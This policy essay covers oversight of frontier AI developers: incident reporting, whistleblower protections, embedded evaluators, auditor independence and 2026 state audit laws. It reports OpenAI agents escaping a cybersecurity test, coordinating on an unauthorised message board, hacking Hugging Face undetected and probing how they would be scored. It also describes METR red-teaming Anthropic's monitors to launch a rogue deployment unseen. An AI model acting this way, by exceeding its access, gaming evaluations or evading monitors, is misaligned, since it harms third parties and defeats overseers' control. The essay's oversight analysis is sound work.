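On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, remove anything that identifies the sender and issue warnings about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension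 if the violation involved no accident or crime and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

The events of July 2026 suggest that AI developers could benefit from something similar. One company's disclosure led another to find three incidents within three days. A confidential system might have warned others sooner, especially about faults in test environments, which one supplier may build for several developers.

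The comparison has limits. The aviation system mainly protects individuals who made honest mistakes, whereas an AI scheme would often protect a large company with commercial reasons to play down what happened. Confidential reports also can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may reflect more danger or more willingness to report. Aviation doesn't rely on these reports alone, since the FAA also inspects airlines and accidents must be reported to separate investigators.

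### Employees who report their employer

A whistleblower can raise an alarm when managers choose not to. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

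The protection covers few people. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a suppressed test result may fall outside it. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late changes weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The omission of outside testers is important because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that another company had built. California's general whistleblower law still protects many workers who report illegal conduct, but a serious danger may not involve any illegal conduct.

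New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois will require confidential reporting channels and protect employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive also protects contractors and former staff, and the AI Office has its own confidential channel.

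### Too few reports, or too many

Even professionals with a duty to report often don't. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of harmful drug reactions and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors were busy, or unsure that the drug had caused the reaction. AI developers have the same uncertainty about causes and a stronger financial reason to conclude that their system wasn't at fault.

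Threatening severe penalties for every missed report can cause the opposite problem, too many reports. American banks and other financial firms, which face heavy fines for overlooking money laundering, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, more than investigators can examine closely. Large numbers of trivial reports lower *p* in the timing formula, because each report gets less attention. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list triage among the choices that California has to make early, along with ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

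A duty to report near misses can avoid flooding the agency with reports if its trigger is specific. A trigger of "unexpected behaviour" would cover thousands of harmless oddities a day, while "unauthorised access by a model to a system outside the developer's control" would have produced four reports from Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. A more specific trigger will also miss new kinds of failure, so the agency would have to revise it regularly and accept voluntary reports of anything it doesn't cover.

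Fear of liability is harder to remove. California's attorney general announced an investigation into OpenAI after the company disclosed its incident, and other developers will have noticed. An exemption from public-records law keeps a report from journalists, but does not by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its records in a lawsuit. Illinois will send reports directly to its attorney general, who also enforces the act. That speeds up enforcement, but it gives up the separation between collector and enforcer that made pilots willing to write to NASA.

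Full immunity would go too far, because people harmed by a model need to be able to sue, and a company could use a prompt report to escape the consequences of recklessness. Under a narrower bargain, the state would reduce its penalty for a company that reported a near miss early and honestly, punish concealment much more heavily, and leave private claims untouched. Current penalties are a weak deterrent to concealment. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to face the act's main duties. A company that feared losing customers over a report might decide that staying silent would cost it less.

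## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Evaluators who work inside a company don't have to wait for it to report a problem. In an *embedded assessment*, a developer gives independent evaluators much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as its employees have, usually in its offices. In most outside testing of frontier models, testers send requests through an *API*, the interface that customers' software uses to reach a model, and study the answers. They can learn a good deal about what the model can do, but little about what the developer does with it.

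### What an API test leaves out

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how developers use their own models. Developers have their most capable models write code, run experiments and monitor other models internally, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face. The danger depends on which systems each model can access and who is monitoring it. A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test remotely, but those outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and the original changes constantly.

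Inside access also helps evaluators find out whether anyone acts on alarms. A monitor may correctly flag a harmful action, but a later filter may discard the flag, or a reviewer may read it only after the harm has occurred. Such gaps may not show up in published figures. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the company's most serious known incident, in July 2026.

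Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which safeguards they distrust or which steps people skip before a deadline. An evaluator who interviews engineers and sits in on meetings can compare what they say with the official procedure.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his task was to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to launch a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught.

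The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR judged that another would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that inside access made a difference. But he examined only some of the monitoring systems. METR's account mentions no check on how staff handled alarms, and no agreed way to escalate a finding if Anthropic had refused to act.

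The visit was part of a wider pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running without human knowledge.

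### The Hugging Face incident

Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and, over several days, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A law that required approval only before release would not have covered it.

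OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI let them return twice to examine more data. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

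The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. About a tenth of the activity of the agents under investigation was missing from the transcripts, and some recorded actions did not match what those agents had done. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They still found that the agents under investigation had largely been trying to learn how the test would score them.

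OpenAI also limited the dates that the investigators could study. Redwood Research's edition of the joint report gives them as 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune describes the request as covering only 7 to 13 July. Both periods ended before OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how it responded.

METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. That statement is valuable, but readers would have to take less on trust if the agreement had set tighter limits on what OpenAI could redact.

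Together, the two engagements show that embedded assessment is practical and can find real faults. Nobody can tell from them how many faults evaluators would miss, because there is no complete list to compare with the evaluators' findings.

### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices, which developers and evaluators should settle before the work starts. Most of them work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

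They want evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls that limit those agents, and *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They know of no embedded assessment that has yet tested security controls directly. Alignment checks should happen during training as well as afterwards, because a model can show a worrying tendency midway through training that is no longer visible in the finished version. This work requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets and evaluators nearly as skilled as its senior researchers.

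Evaluators should be able to test systems, question staff and read documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refuses a request should give a specific reason. However, tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, employees may speak less freely in front of an outsider, and a court may order an evaluator to hand over documents that the developer shared. A US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

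**How long to stay.** The recommendation is for evaluators to be present continuously. A fixed-length visit is easier to staff and budget for, but it can end just as the evaluators find something unexpected, and its findings go out of date as the developer changes its systems. Permanent evaluators can check that a repair still works three months later. They also shorten the wait between checks, although that helps little if the checks are weak.

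Even permanent evaluators should open a targeted investigation after a serious incident or material change. Where a continuous presence isn't yet possible, the paper treats regular reviews of flexible length as acceptable, with extra reviews after such events. The extra reviews depend on the developer reporting the event. Unannounced visits would show ordinary conditions more accurately, but vetting people and arranging access at short notice is hard, and developers may be less willing to agree to them. The paper discusses such visits but doesn't include them in its main recommendations.

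A written agreement between the evaluators and the developer should cover access, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and legal protection for evaluators who stay within the agreed scope. Evaluators should control their own reports and have no significant commercial ties to the developer. Such agreements take time to negotiate and can't cover every request in advance. Strict confidentiality clauses could also give the developer too much control over evaluators' notes.

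Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months, including their evidence, their doubts and any recommendations the developer has not carried out. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, explaining why it had rejected any recommendation. More detail helps readers judge the evidence, but it takes longer to clear for publication and may help attackers. An exit clause, which lets the developer block publication, might persuade reluctant companies to take part. It would also let them suppress the most damaging reports, and the public would then learn little more than that a review took place.

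A named senior employee responsible for safety would receive the evaluators' findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The employee may have reasons to play down bad news, and the board may lack independence or the power to force a change. The proposal would eventually add a government body as a last resort, but it acknowledges that this could put off developers while participation is voluntary.

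This last choice has the largest effect on whether an embedded assessment counts as continuing oversight. An evaluator who can go no further than the developer's board cannot turn to an enforcing authority, as a British lift examiner can. If the board decides to accept the danger, the evaluator's only recourse is the next public report. Publicity may persuade a company to make a cheap repair, but it is less likely to make the company suspend a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

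### Secrets, security and cost

An evaluator who spends months inside a developer will learn commercially valuable information, some of it unrelated to safety. Developers can limit the risk of leaks with company laptops, activity logs, separate work areas and a ban on taking copies away. They can also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk than ordinary employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

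On-site access is often more secure than remote access. A remote tester who needs to examine a model's inner workings must connect over the internet, and a thief who stole the tester's password might reach the model too. On-site testers can work in a locked room on a machine that the developer controls. They are still additional people with access to sensitive systems, so embedding them is more secure only when the evaluation requires deep access, which an ordinary test of a model's chemistry knowledge does not.

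Cost is a more serious constraint, mainly because so few people can do the work. A team of six at each of eight developers would need 48 specialists, and more to allow for rotation. Evaluation organisations would have to move many of them from testing new models. But the salaries would be worth paying if the evaluators prevented another incident like the Hugging Face one, which OpenAI said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

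### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

American regulators have kept staff inside nuclear plants and large banks for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets, as Charnock and colleagues note.

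| | Nuclear plants | Largest national banks | Frontier developers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | At least two inspectors per plant | Often dozens; about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | One at Anthropic, three at OpenAI |
| Length of stay | Permanent presence; up to seven years per inspector | Permanent presence; about five years for the lead examiner | Three weeks; six days |
| Access | Equal to plant employees', by regulation | All the bank's affairs; examiners can question staff under oath | What the developer agrees to |
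| Who can act | The NRC can fine the owner or order a shutdown | The OCC can impose fines, prohibit practices and seek to remove managers | The developer |

Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an office, and employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Yet in March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found it. NRC staff had known of several warning signs without recognising their importance, and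 the agency had asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer.

Traders in one unit of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 in the "London Whale" affair. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had withheld important information about the trades from the OCC. But the bank's routine reports had also shown the unit repeatedly exceeding its risk limits, and OCC examiners had not followed up.

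Both regulators had a right of entry, but the inspectors at Davis-Besse didn't understand what the signs meant, and the examiners at JPMorgan Chase didn't pursue the breaches they could see. An evaluator with a staff badge at an AI company could fail in the same ways, especially with millions of transcripts to review.

Davis-Besse also illustrates how a good reputation can make inspectors less curious. Daily contact adds to that risk, since it is awkward to accuse people one knows well, and some evaluators may hope to work for the developer later. Regulators respond with rotation and waiting periods. For one year after leaving, for example, senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they examined. Rotation has a drawback in AI, because each newcomer must learn a complicated private system. Charnock et al. suggest that the embedded team's colleagues outside the developer could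 periodically review the team's findings. This would preserve more of the team's knowledge than rotation, but the reviewers would see only what the team had recorded, so some rotation would still be worthwhile.

### An invitation and a right of entry

After the OpenAI investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

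These promises have some force because breaking them would be embarrassing, and voluntary projects can start without waiting for a legislature. But a host company can narrow the subject, delay a request or decline to renew the arrangement. The developers with the most to hide can stay out and avoid the lawsuits and bad publicity that a frank report might bring on a participating company.

When inspectors have a legal right of entry, a company that refuses them faces legal consequences. A nuclear operator that shuts out its inspector breaks a federal rule and risks its licence. American meat plants face a stricter rule and may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. But no law required OpenAI to let the METR and Redwood team question the model that had led the attack.

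California may soon consider such an obligation. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place state-assigned embedded evaluators at large frontier developers. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines "large" as spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The bill would also extend incident reporting to events like those of summer 2026, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

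The bill would connect the evaluators to California's emergency office, which could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state's attorney general is a sponsor. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill and expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. He also reports that individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it.

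Engineers may be less candid with evaluators assigned by the state than with those their company invited. An engineer who would tell METR about a shortcut might say nothing to someone whose notes could reach the attorney general. The state could reduce this problem by keeping interviews confidential unless they reveal a serious danger. It could also require companies to give evaluators access to systems and records, including logs, so that evaluators depend less on what people choose to say.

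AB 1 is still a bill, and Congress could block parts of it. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years after enactment pre-empt state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. If Congress passed it without a federal right of entry, evaluators would again depend on invitations from the companies they examine.

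## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

From 2028, Illinois's law will require every large developer it covers to have an outside audit each year, and each developer will hire its own auditor. Companies already hire their own financial auditors, and European medical device manufacturers hire their own certifiers. A known weakness of this arrangement is that the auditor's income depends on the company it is judging.

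### Five parts of independence

An auditor's independence depends on whether it is a separate organisation, who selects it, who pays it, whether it sells the client anything else, whether it can publish what it finds, and whether anyone checks its work. An auditor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR and Redwood Research, for example, took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI limited the dates they could study and could redact their report.

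The client decides whether to hire the auditor again and prefers a clean report, so an auditor that wants more work may lose money by reporting a serious fault. It will seldom lose money by overlooking the fault, because readers usually can't tell an honest clean report from a lenient one.

Let *F* be the future fees that an auditor would lose by reporting a fault, *q* the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens, including fines and other clients. Honesty pays when:

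*q* × *L* > *F*

Suppose a contract is worth $1 million a year and the auditor expects to keep it for five years, so *F* is $5 million. If only one false report in 20 comes to light, *q* is 0.05 and *L* has to exceed $100 million. A small evaluation organisation doesn't have $100 million to lose, so a larger fine would not help. A regulator can instead reduce *F*, by taking the choice of auditor and the payment away from the client, or raise *q*, by checking more of the auditor's work.

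Many auditors are honest even when it costs them money, and those who aren't may not notice their own bias. But Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers for access to the next model. That gives even unpaid evaluators a reason to soften their conclusions.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its emissions and wrote a report for the state regulator. The rules already limited how many factories an audit team could take on and how long it could keep a client.

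Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year randomised trial covered 473 plants. They left 240 under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
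- Independent technical staff went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed closely with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while actual emissions were much more spread out. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

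The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. That was a modest fall relative to how widely the plants' emissions varied, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than the auditors' skill or character, made the difference.

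The trial introduced its main changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished extreme violations. Accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if plants had expected the regulator to ignore them.

### A market with very few clients

Gujarat had hundreds of plants to audit, and measuring smoke is a fairly common skill. Frontier AI, by contrast, has perhaps ten large developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models, many of them in government institutes.

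Assigning auditors would still work in such a small market. If only three organisations were qualified, a public body could decide which one examined each developer and for how long. A developer might guess which auditor was coming, but it couldn't reward a lenient auditor by renewing its contract. Finding three with no conflicts of interest would be difficult, since many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but let other specialists take part if they disclosed theirs.

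Central payment may be even more useful in AI than in Gujarat. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with eight clients paying equal fees would get 12.5% of its income from each, and one with four would get 25%. If a fund paid the fees, no developer could threaten to withdraw its share.

The money for audits could come from a levy on developers, from insurers, or from businesses that rely on the models in high-stakes work. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but they have less reason to worry about a catastrophe whose cost would far exceed their policy limits. Brundage and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend any one of these arrangements, but they want progress on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors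 before the auditing business grows much larger.

Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure a chimney a few days after the first, but two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A regulator could still rerun a sample of the auditor's tests and compare the records the auditor cited with the developer's logs. It could also plant known faults in a practice system and count how many the auditor found. That would measure competence too, which matters more in AI because an honest auditor may not know how to find the problem.

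### Breast implants, airliners and company accounts

In Europe, manufacturers of medical devices choose and pay private certifiers, which governments authorise. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From 2001 PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women received PIP implants before French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

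TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors could have learned from PIP's purchase records that it was buying too little of the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it.

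People often cite PIP in arguments about whether companies should pay their own auditors, but the certifier's methods may have mattered more. Even a publicly funded auditor would probably have missed the fraud if it had announced every visit and never compared the company's purchases with its production. The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

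Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX were even less independent. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the design on the agency's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. MCAS, a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself, contributed to the two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

The US House transportation committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly, a delay that Boeing's own analysis treated as potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported possible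 undue pressure.

The crashes show the danger of letting a company's managers pressure the employees who act for the regulator. They do not show that manufacturers' staff should never do any checking, because delegation had been part of aircraft certification for decades, during which flying became very safe. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new company employee who would act for it, and created penalties for managers who interfere with these employees' work.

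The auditing of American company accounts can be compared before and after reform. In 2000, before the reform, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The large audit firms also reviewed one another at the time. A month after Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, Andersen announced that a rival, Deloitte, had reviewed its practice and given it a clean report.

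The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended that system for companies listed on the stock market. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them or bar them from the market. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the board. The act also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required independent directors, instead of managers, to hire the auditor. The company being audited still pays for the audit.

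Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied how the board's inspections affected auditors of US-listed foreign companies. Some foreign governments had blocked its inspectors, so he could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it agrees with the Gujarat result on repeat checks.

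Inspection did not make auditing reliable. In 2023 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board tends to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also cheat on inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors, with power to withdraw their accreditation. The KPMG case is a good reason for such a board to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect, even from auditors who used to work for it.

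### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easy to misread if it doesn't explain how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies in its conclusions, not how safe the developer is. For example, a thorough audit could show with high confidence that a developer is dangerous.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Independence required |
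|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system through an API, with some private documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods between jobs; income from varied clients |
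| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Payment from someone other than the developer |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company and its computing hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

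When a developer states that it has trained no secret models, an AAL-1 auditor accepts the statement. An AAL-2 auditor looks at samples of the computing records but could miss a training run that the developer left out. An AAL-3 auditor accounts for all major uses of the developer's computers, and an AAL-4 auditor also tests whether someone has tampered with the hardware that produces the records.

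Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Cost is a weak objection to AAL-2, because $1 million is a small expense for any developer that the state laws count as large.

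The levels link thoroughness with independence, so they do not require someone other than the client to pay the auditor until AAL-3. The Gujarat auditors misreported some of the simplest measurements an auditor can make, which suggests that separate payment would be worthwhile at the lower levels too.

A single grade can also hide the fact that an audit was strong in some respects and weak in others. METR's three-week visit to Anthropic was as short as many AAL-1 audits. Its evaluator had much deeper access than an API provides, but studied only part of the monitoring system. Readers would learn more from separate grades for access, coverage and independence.

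### Which audits the state should do itself

The state could do audits with its own staff, so that auditors aren't paid by the companies they check. To find a way to decide when this makes sense, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine existing regimes, mostly American, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

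The study scored each industry on conditions such as the severity of possible harm, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. It also scored how much public bodies did at each stage of an audit, from writing the method to collecting and judging the evidence. Public bodies tended to do more where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, plant staff help to collect evidence, but public officials judge it.

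Frontier AI shares several of these conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most important safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine how a company is run and how it protects its computers, because other industries already have experts in both. They could also run tests that only involve sending a model questions and reading its answers.

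The practical advantage of this division is that officials with security clearances would run the tests that expose a developer's most valuable secrets, while private firms would do the work that needs many people quickly. But each auditor might see only part of a problem. A private auditor could find that a safety committee was weak without knowing that public testers had just found a dangerous ability that the committee would have to judge. One of the auditors would need the authority to combine the findings.

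The method can't show that the recommended division works, because Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine regimes prevented harm. They assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of its industry, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause. They also used some rough measures, estimating public concern from the number of news search results and the scarcity of skills from salaries. Aviation scored high for public involvement, yet its regulator had delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

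### The audit laws of 2026

*SB 813* (2026), a hearing analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises what Illinois's SB 315 will require. Developers must give their auditors all the material reasonably necessary for the yearly audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the report, while the developer gives the public a high-level summary.

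The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no detailed standards that the frontier AI field accepts. Auditors will therefore have to choose among competing methods, and a developer can choose the auditor whose methods suit it. The signature may help a little, because researchers have found better results in financial audits when lead auditors sign their findings.

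California started by regulating auditors instead of requiring audits. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations*, private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending any that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their work or have cybersecurity lapses.

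Nobody has to hire one of these organisations, because the framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. An audited company can use its audit as evidence in a lawsuit, but the audit does not settle the case.

Earlier versions of SB 813 went further. Under one, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when it caused harm, unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. A later version would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners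 could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed the change but still thought a state scheme premature. Working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will now help the agency identify suitable standards.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may examine the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Under the rules given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine their own work or have interests that would impair their judgement, though reasonable fees from the client do not count as such an interest. They also may not assign anyone who, while employed by the client in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit.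 Their reports must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they received, which would help readers notice if a developer had withheld something. But the report goes to the client, and the act does not require anyone to publish it.

The final law also dropped a rule that barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, which was in the 2025 version of the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

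The agency may investigate complaints about registered auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Unlike the PCAOB, it does not have to inspect a sample of their work. It will therefore depend on complaints to find bad audits, but the people who know most about an audit will usually be the auditor and a satisfied client, who have little reason to complain. AB 1405 does protect auditors' employees who report misconduct.

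| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Every year from 2028 | No | Twice a year |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Rules on conflicts | Auditor discloses them | Bars interests that would impair independence | Federal agency sets them |
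| Who sees the results? | State officials; public gets a summary | The client | Federal agency; public gets combined findings |
| Who checks the auditor? | Officials can read the reports | State agency, mainly after complaints | Federal agency licenses and disciplines |

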